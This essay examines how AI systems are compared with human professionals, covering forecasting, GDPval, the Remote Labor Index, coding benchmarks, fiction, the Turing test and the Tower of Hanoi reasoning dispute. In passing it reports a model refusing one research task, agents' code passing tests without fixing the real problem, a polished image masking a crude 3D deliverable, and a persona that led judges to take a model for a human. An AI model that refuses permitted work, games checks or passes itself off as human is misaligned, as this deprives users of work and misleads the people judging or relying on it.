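The bots have clearly closed much of the gap since mid-2025, but the summer result is weaker evidence of equality than its p-value of 0.935 may suggest. With that p-value, the professionals' lead of 0.26 points implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from a lead of about 6 points for the bots to about 6.5 for the professionals. That rules out anything like the 20-point gap of 2025, but not a moderate advantage for either side. By the definition of parity that Hassan and colleagues used for translation, the bots would already have reached parity in late 2024, when they were almost 9 points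 behind.

Wilson's individual rankings give yet another picture of the summer data. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but four others finished outside the top ten. The teams could still tie because the professional team's forecasts included those of its weaker members.

The choice of bots mattered even more than the choice of professionals. A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals, so the near-tie applies only to the ten best bots. An organisation that picked a bot at random could not expect it to match a professional team, and it might not match a single professional.

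### The best of a few experts

Matching the best human attempt is harder than matching the average one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models plan experiments in AI research by comparing them with the best human attempt. Each of its eight tasks poses a research problem, such as how to select data for training a language model. The model or human expert decides what experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Every model and expert gets the same coding agent and up to 40 hours on one graphics processor, the kind of chip used for AI training.

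Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human baseline. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

The main measure is how much processor time the model and the expert need to reach the same score:

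compute multiplier = expert's processor time / model's processor time

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker attempt's final score. If an expert takes the full 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30 over repeated runs, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, so the model was significantly more efficient than the experts' best attempts, although the size of its lead is uncertain. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gave almost the same result.

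This baseline is demanding because it compares the model's average run with the best human attempt, but that attempt is the best from only a few people. If each of the 24 experts attempted one task, each task had three experts on average. When skill follows a bell curve, the best of three people is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, around the 80th percentile, while the best of 24 is nearly 2 standard deviations above it, around the 97th. If all 24 had attempted every task, Opus 5.5 would have faced a much stronger baseline and might have lost its lead.

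An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was pay. The model might have done even better with an equal budget.

The tasks may have favoured the models, since each came with a fast and reliable way to score solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts also hadn't worked under this harder condition, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would have beaten the model.

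TasteVal supports the claim that, on well-defined problems with quick feedback, Opus 5.5 uses experiments more efficiently than the best of a few experts. It can't show that the model is a better researcher, partly because nobody in the study had to choose which problem was worth working on. The strongest experts were also better at recognising when an improvement was noise. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored smaller gains, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

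Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the machines' final solutions for originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and by the same standard, neither did any of the experts' solutions.

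## Who grades AI on professional and creative work, and on which tasks?

TasteVal scored every solution automatically, but a market report or a short story has no automatic score, so someone has to judge it. Researchers must then choose which judges to use, how much to show them and which work to test. The same choices changed the verdicts in translation.

### A day of office work, judged blind

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to compare AI models with experienced professionals on ordinary desk work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all, from lawyers to property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files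 attached, and a professional's finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a client from a price spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

The main results come from 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked the finished files without being told who or what had made them. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, while raters in most translation studies spent about a minute on each segment.

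The grading was not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders might recognize a model by its style, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When a second group of experts reviewed tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of their ratings.

Appearance may have swayed some graders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat formatting won points even where the content was no better, since the models did worse on plain text. OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its files for errors and bad formatting. Favoring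 good formatting isn't necessarily a bias, though, because a client who pays for a slide deck expects readable slides.

### What is a tie worth?

In the 2025 results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models were "approaching parity" on many tasks.

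A score of 50% for wins and ties together is not parity. Suppose a model wins 10% of comparisons, ties 40% and loses 50%. It scores 50% although it loses five times as often as it wins. If it wins 30%, ties 40% and loses 30%, the two sides really are level, but the model scores 70%, and so does the human. Giving each side half of the ties avoids this problem:

score = share of wins + (share of ties / 2)

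Two people level on this measure always score 50% each.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports wins and ties separately for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The last three columns are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins and ties | Half of the ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort setting | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 60.5% |

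The two versions are 3 points apart if ties count as successes and 10 points apart if only wins do. If every tie went to the professionals, GPT-5.2 Pro would still be ahead of them, and the second model would be level with them at 50%. With 220 tasks, chance can't plausibly explain GPT-5.2 Pro's 60 wins for every 26 losses, so its work was superhuman in the sense that it beat the professionals' work on this test.

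Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins and ties together, because on some tasks nobody could improve much on the professional's version. Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, shows only wins by default on its GDPval page, with the combined figure as an option.

The scores have since risen further. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a combined rate of wins and ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, without separating wins from ties. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard version, so gaps of 2 or 3 points between models probably mean little.

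OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, leaves GDPval out of its result tables. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own adaptation of GDPval and rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the older model should win about 56% of direct comparisons. Brand and Burnham explain that an earlier version of this adaptation had an AI judge compare models with one another and left out the professionals' work. Such a test can rank models but can't show whether any of them is at human level.

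A high win rate also saves less time than it may seem to, because someone has to check the output. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for an expert who tries a model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's own time

GPT-5 alone was about 90 times as fast as the experts. But with 109 minutes of checking and a 39% win rate, the expected time is about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working unaided. If the win rate were 85% and everything else stayed the same, the expected time would be about 175 minutes, most of it spent on checking.

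### Would a client accept the work?

In October 2025, within weeks of GDPval's release, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a test with a very different result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them real commissions that freelancers had completed through the online marketplace Upwork. One asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if a majority find that its work fulfils the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it.

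The best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). UNU's *Beyond the Hype* said that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work, a month after Axios reported that AI was nearly on par with humans in office work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals from their own work | Mostly completed freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
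| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Do judges know which work is human? | No, but they may guess | Yes |
| Average time per judgement | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best system in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Highest score since | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

Both tests included GPT-5, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference, and a stricter standard probably doesn't either. The experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses on GDPval rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest usable or even better than the professional's work. If that 29% holds for all its losses, roughly 80% of GPT-5's GDPval work was at least usable.

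Project length is a more obvious explanation, but the evidence on it is mixed. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the time a project took the freelancer increases. METR's time horizons for software depend on the opposite assumption, that success rates fall as tasks get longer.

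The most likely reason is the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, which models were already good at. By contrast, their own test leaves out projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming. Brand and Burnham note that this tilts the test towards multimedia. In 2025, AI agents delivered floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches and an eight-second video where the brief asked for eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos and written reports.

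Neither test covers work that depends on other people. In both, the model gets a complete brief and must deliver one finished product, with no questions to the client and no revisions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was wanted. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with near-perfect scores would not fully automate these jobs, but would lead people to do more delegating and checking.

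### How reliable is a 94% agreement rate?

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is well above GDPval's 71%, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree on about 95% of them. Individual evaluators may have accepted more than 2.5% before the majority vote, so their agreement may still have been better than chance. But the overall rate doesn't show whether they agreed about the few good projects, which determine the score. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

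The Center for AI Safety has since tested whether an AI could replace the human evaluators. It built an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them, and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, the agent accepted far more work than human evaluators did.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models used for tuning | 3.3% | About 3% |
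| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at operating 3D software. The AI judge mostly ranked the models correctly, so it may be good enough for tracking progress, but its verdicts would make GPT-5.5 appear almost three times as capable as it was.

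Human evaluators gave Claude Fable 5 the highest score so far, 15.8%, which Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also lists. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, had reported 16.1% in July. With 240 projects, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 21%. The rise from 2.5% is much too large to be chance, but the newer models also had better software, more time and larger budgets, which account for part of the rise.

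### Code that passes the tests

Programming seems easier to judge because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, gives an AI a reported problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on its fix. In a real project, the people responsible for the code, called maintainers, read proposed changes and decide whether to merge them.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the benchmark's tests with the judgment of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by AI agents. They would have merged only about half of those that passed the tests. According to the developer news site daily.dev, their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate.

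Maintainers can be inconsistent or overly strict, so a rejection doesn't always mean the AI's change was bad. To account for this, METR also had them review changes written by people and used those results as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the test-passing AI changes, the AI's adjusted rate would be 40/80, or 50%.

The maintainers objected to more than style. The Decoder reports that many of the rejected changes passed the tests but did not fix the underlying problem, and that others broke code elsewhere in the project. A test suite checks only what its writer thought of, so AI-written code can pass it and still be unacceptable to the person who has to maintain it.

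METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Tests can also reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests written for one particular fix may reject a different fix that works equally well.

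FrontierCode, from the AI coding company Cognition, tries to measure directly whether maintainers would merge AI-written code. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the original version, for which more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept. Cognition turned their standards into tests and scoring rubrics, so the maintainers do not read every submission. Cognition says these tests and rubrics accept bad code 81% less often than a successor to SWE-bench does.

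Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the headline figure is a weighted score, and that a submission gets zero if it fails any requirement the maintainers consider essential. The score therefore differs from the share of changes a maintainer would merge, which Cognition reports separately. OpenAI's tables list scores of 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the main set of 100 tasks. OpenAI had told its model to follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". This instruction is sensible in practice, but it could give OpenAI's model an advantage if rival models didn't get it.

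Nobody can say how close these two models are to human level without knowing how human developers would score on their first attempt at the same tasks, so scores of about 53% don't mean that the models are halfway there.

### When experts preferred the machine's prose

Fiction has no tests to pass, and readers may reasonably want different things from it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate the styles of well-known authors in short excerpts. Readers then compared a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The study collected 10,920 judgements from 516 college-educated general readers and 28 readers trained in a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programme, the usual graduate degree for writers.

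The researchers had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write from a prompt containing instructions and examples. They also had ChatGPT write after fine-tuning it, which means training it further, on an author's complete works. The results below are odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a ratio above 1 favours the AI.

| Readers | How the AI was set up | Closeness to the author's style | Writing quality |
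|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Prompt | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| General | Prompt | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.82 |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuning | 8.16 | 1.87 |

On quality, readers with MFA training strongly preferred the human writers to prompted models, while general readers preferred the AI. After fine-tuning, the MFA-trained readers preferred the AI on both questions, and general readers favoured it too. The expert readers had evidently not been rejecting AI prose on principle. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the change came largely because fine-tuning removed habits, such as clichés, that had counted against the prompted models.

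The odds ratios make these preferences look stronger than they were. General readers' odds ratio was 1.82, but they chose the AI in only 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Simple odds of 1.82 to 1 would mean 65%. The ratio seems to divide the AI's odds of winning by the human's, which squares the odds. If so, MFA-trained readers judging quality chose the prompted AI's writing about 26% of the time and the fine-tuned AI's about 58%.

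General readers hardly agreed about quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers). They may just like different books, as Chakrabarty and colleagues expected, whereas low agreement among translation raters often means that they have missed errors. A publisher who wants to know what will sell may therefore care more about the judgments of the 516 general readers than those of the 28 trained ones.

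The human writers also had the unusual task of imitating another author's style in a short passage instead of writing in their own voice. A model trained on everything that author has published has an obvious advantage at this. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model supports a claim about short imitations, but it is weak evidence that the model would write better original stories or whole novels.

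### Five minutes to find the human

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in written conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge chat with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. If judges can't tell them apart, they should pick the AI about half the time.

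Some of the models had only basic instructions, while others were also told to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Model | Judged to be the human, with persona | Judged to be the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, a single paragraph of instructions, judges picked it as the human significantly more often than the real person. Llama's result with the persona didn't differ significantly from an even split. Without the persona, judges picked each model well under half the time.

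The 73% mostly reflects the judges' expectations, since a machine can't be more human than a person. The judges seem to have associated slang and a casual manner with people, and the persona used more of both than some of the real people did. The judges were undergraduates at one university and online workers, as were the human partners. Someone who studies chatbots might look for different clues, and an hour-long chat would leave more time to catch a contradiction. The result supports the claim that a model could pass as a person in a short chat with these judges, which is worrying for anyone trying to prevent online fraud, but it doesn't measure how well the model thinks.

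### Where translation is a poor guide

Judges need to see more than the piece under review to catch some errors. A code change can pass its own tests and still break another part of the project, much as the translation that changed a festival's name between sentences could look correct one sentence at a time. The AI judge that accepted too many freelance projects made the same kind of mistake as inattentive translation raters. Both could still rank systems while misjudging how far those systems were from human work.

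The translation evidence is less useful for predicting whether experts will prefer human or machine work. In the 2018 case, more careful judging usually helped the human translator, but MFA-trained readers preferred the fine-tuned model, and GDPval's professionals now mostly prefer the machine's work to their peers' work. Microsoft's raters also judged systems that could translate a sentence in only one way, so they had no equivalent of the persona that doubled GPT-4.5's success rate.

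The choice of tasks matters far more for professional and creative work than for translation. In Microsoft's headline sample, switching from Chinese-origin to English-origin sentences changed the gap between human and machine by less than 7 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5's success rate was more than 20 times as high on GDPval as on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests used paid professional work as the standard.

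## Can a test hide what a machine can do?

Most of the design flaws in the translation studies made machines look closer to human translators than they were. A flawed test can also make people look better than a machine at something both do equally well.

### Knowing how, and showing it

Psychologists distinguish competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). A fluent English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists rely on it when they compare adults with infants or animals. A baby who keeps dropping toys may know that things fall but have poor control of its hands. When researchers showed infants objects that seemed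 to float, the infants stared longer, as if surprised.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or choose a version of the task that suits each. In one example, some image-recognition programs that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This looked like a bizarre mistake, but people who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

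This argument could excuse any failure unless it is tested. Firestone's approach is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the gap closes. Sometimes it doesn't. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. None of the three adjustments could plausibly explain that failure, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference. Those networks are now old, but the method still applies.

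In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) makes the related charge that critics score machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". For example, critics called neural networks data-hungry because the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people also learn from more examples than common sense suggests. Translation researchers risk the same mistake when they assume that the human translation must be the best. Testing real people helps guard against this, because the comparison then includes their mistakes.

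### People who had practised

In one study of grammar, people had better conditions than the models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match verbs to their subjects in nested sentences. In "The letters that the lawyer near the windows reads are old", for example, "reads" goes with "lawyer" and "are" with "letters", although other nouns are closer. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

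Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences with no explanation of the task. When Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, meant to match what the people had been given, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

A few examples in a prompt may not equal human training, and a model has read far more text than any person. But the original comparison could not show that people were better at the grammar itself, because people also got more help with the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this kind of mismatch as a problem.

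The form of the question can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, compared two ways of testing whether a model can distinguish a grammatical sentence, such as "every child has studied", from an ungrammatical one, such as "every child have studied". The first was to ask the model which sentence was better, and the second was to check which one it assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, probably because the first also requires the separate skill of answering questions about grammar.

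### Did reasoning collapse, or did the test?

A larger dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

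The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four puzzles. Near that point the models also began to show less working, although they had room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning abilities that generalise.

The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution because the boat held only three people, yet the models scored zero for failing them. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these puzzles. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The impossible puzzles therefore made the collapse look more complete but didn't cause it.

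In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini could therefore write out nearly 200 correct moves when the routine was simple, but that is only weak evidence that it can plan.

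### Too long to write out

Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised a different objection to the Tower of Hanoi results. It argued that the models had either reached their output limit or cut their answers short. Models write in tokens, which are short chunks of text. Lawsen counts about 10 tokens per move, and Apple allowed up to 64,000.

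| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the solution for 13 disks within that limit, and Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12. But the limit can't explain why models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

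Some models may have failed because they didn't try to work through the moves. Lawrence Chan of METR reproduced part of the study for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working through them. A program that checks only the list would count this as a failure of reasoning. This doesn't explain the failures at eight disks either, where Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

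A third explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of a perfect solution = *p*^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that made each move with 99.9% accuracy would solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with 12, even though it was no worse at any single move. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that models fail on longer versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes carrying out the steps, not because they can't reason. It also finds that accuracy per step falls as the number of steps grows.

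However, a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with 12 disks. If it erred at a constant rate, its first error should come at about the same move in both puzzles.

Later experiments changed how the models gave their answers:

| Change to the Tower of Hanoi test | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a program that prints the solution (Lawsen) | Very high accuracy with 15 disks, in a small number of trials |
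| Give a few moves at a time (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | Still failed at about eight disks |
| Two copies of the model take turns (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | Struggled from four disks |
| Make one move at a time in a simulated puzzle that reports each new position (Su and colleagues) | Failed with fewer disks than when writing the whole solution at once |

The last row comes from *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), in which the models often returned to positions they had already visited. The second and fourth rows are good evidence that output length was not the main cause, since the models no longer had to write one long answer. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and the models they connected to the simulated puzzle all lacked extended reasoning.

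The program in the first row is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem, because it appears in textbooks and the models had probably seen it in training. It does show that the models knew the method, which may be why giving them the algorithm in Apple's experiment didn't help.

Apple's critics made mistakes too. The first version of Lawsen's reply overestimated how much the models had to write, because it assumed that they repeated the whole list of moves at every step. The Decoder reports that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke, and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls it "error-ridden". The reply's point about the impossible puzzles is still correct. In one passage, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues mistakenly describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having many solutions, although by their own rule these puzzles have none.

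After these corrections, the results still show that reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred moves of the Tower of Hanoi by hand. That is a real weakness, but much narrower than a collapse of reasoning. It also doesn't show that the models are below human level, because Apple didn't test people on the puzzles. Chan admits that he almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake.

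### When judges know who did the work

A judge who dislikes AI may give work a lower score just because a machine made it. Researchers can measure this by showing the same text to two randomly chosen groups and telling one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. Any difference in their scores beyond chance then comes from the label.

Even a small penalty matters when machines and people perform about equally well. If judges give a machine 3 points less out of 100 because they know it is the author, a machine that is as good as people will appear 3 points worse.

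The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index knew which work was the AI's, and bias against AI may have lowered its scores somewhat, though many of its failures in 2025 were too obvious for bias to explain. Hiding who did the work doesn't fully prevent this bias if graders can recognise an AI's style, as GDPval's graders may sometimes have done.

### How much help is fair?

A test can also understate a system's ability because the researchers didn't draw out its best performance, which AI researchers call under-elicitation. GPT-5, for example, scored higher on GDPval after OpenAI told it to check its files. Results can also depend on how long a model gets to think. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small experimental model that had to work out why someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few internal steps, it favoured the answer that the jars were too big. After more steps,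 it correctly favoured the answer that the glow sticks were too big. A researcher who had allowed only a few steps would have concluded that the model couldn't solve the problem.

*Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", given appropriate conditions. By that standard, Claude's half-hearted answers to the nine-disk puzzle are poor evidence of what it could do. But the definition does not specify which conditions are appropriate.

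Shojaee and colleagues at Apple disagree with Chan about whether models should be allowed to use tools in a test. Shojaee and colleagues compare their puzzles to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots already include. Letting the model write a program makes sense when testing whether an AI product can solve the puzzle, but not when testing whether the model can follow a long procedure step by step. In either case, a fair human baseline would allow people the same tools.

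Some help changes what is being tested. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It split the puzzle into single moves, had models vote on each one, and accepted a move once it was a set number of votes, *k*, ahead. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, then

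chance of accepting the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

A model that is right 99% of the time would have almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If each move were decided by a vote, and the winning answer needed a lead of four votes, the chance would be about 99%. The assumptions are generous, because models often repeat one another's mistakes, but the calculation shows how much voting can reduce errors.

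The successful run is evidence that a system built from language models can carry out a very long task reliably. It isn't evidence that a single model can keep track of a million moves, because splitting the task removed the need to. Lampinen's prompt, by contrast, showed the models what the task was, but they still had to do all the grammar themselves.

Extra help can also bias a test in the machine's favour. If researchers try 50 prompts on the test items and report the best result, part of the improvement will be luck. They can avoid this by using separate items to choose the prompt. People taking the test should also get a comparable chance to practise.

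### Do critics change the test after the machine has passed?

For years, translation researchers had machines judged on single sentences, and few objected while the machines were losing. Soon after Microsoft's system tied with human translators, critics called for professional raters and tests on whole articles. Chan sees a longer pattern and lists claims, going back to the 1960s, about what neural networks can't do. Later systems overcame many of these supposed limits. Millière and Rathkopf add that researchers often ask whether a language model's success reflects real ability, but seldom whether its failure reflects a real lack of it.

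The main reply is that a test good enough to compare weak systems may be too coarse for strong ones. In this invented example, the numbers are errors per 100 sentences:

| Translator | Errors visible in a single sentence | Errors visible only across sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 4 |
| Older machine | 60 | 10 |
| Newer machine | 10 | 10 |

The older machine makes 56 more errors than the human translator, and raters who see only single sentences can find 50 of them, so ignoring context hardly affects the result. The newer machine makes only six more errors than the human, and the same raters can't see any of them. Showing raters the whole article doesn't require a higher standard of good translation, since readers always wanted the sentences to fit together.

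Results in translation support this reply. The 2019 English-to-German system still tied with the human translator when Toral re-tested it, and in 2025 machine translations beat human ones in most languages on harder texts that raters saw in context. If critics had chosen stricter tests only to make machines lose, the machines should have kept losing.

A new test is harder to defend if it changes the claim being tested. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Bowers and colleagues argue that matching human scores in object recognition is weak evidence that a network recognises objects the way people do. That is a good reason to test more strictly how the network works, but not to withdraw a claim that it labels photographs as accurately as people.

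The charge of moving standards is also partly fair when researchers re-examine only the tests that machines won. Re-testing can then correct mistakes that favoured machines but leaves in place those that favoured people. Lampinen found the unequal instructions in the grammar study by re-examining a test that people had won.

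## How should a test of human-level performance be designed and reported?

Läubli and colleagues recommended in 2020 that raters judge whole documents, partly because doing so "increases the rating gap between human and machine translation". They also recommended professional raters, partly because professionals saw a difference that other raters missed. Choosing a design because it widens the gap is risky. Such a design is more sensitive if the human translator really is better but biased if the two are equal, and the size of the gap can't show which is true. Evaluators who choose a design this way can also be accused of moving the standard.

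### Criteria that ignore the winner

A better reason for choosing a design is one that would hold whichever side won. The translation research suggests five:

- The texts, people and conditions match the use that the claim is about.
- Raters find errors that the researchers have planted in both sides' work.
- Raters agree with one another clearly more often than chance.
- Both sides get the same information about the task.
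- The researchers fix the design before they see any results.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) have already tried something similar with language models in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, which compared ways of scoring small models during training. Two reasonable-looking methods ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, and the model that came first under one came last under the other. To choose between methods, the team used checks that do not depend on which model is best: whether scores rose as a model saw more data, were clearly above random guessing, and ranked the models consistently from one stage of training to the next.

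The study included no human baseline, but its first check can be adapted. A model should improve with training, so a good test should detect the improvement. Similarly, a contract is worse after someone changes a correct date to a wrong one. Raters who can't reliably tell which version is better are unlikely to notice a subtle difference between a person's work and a machine's.

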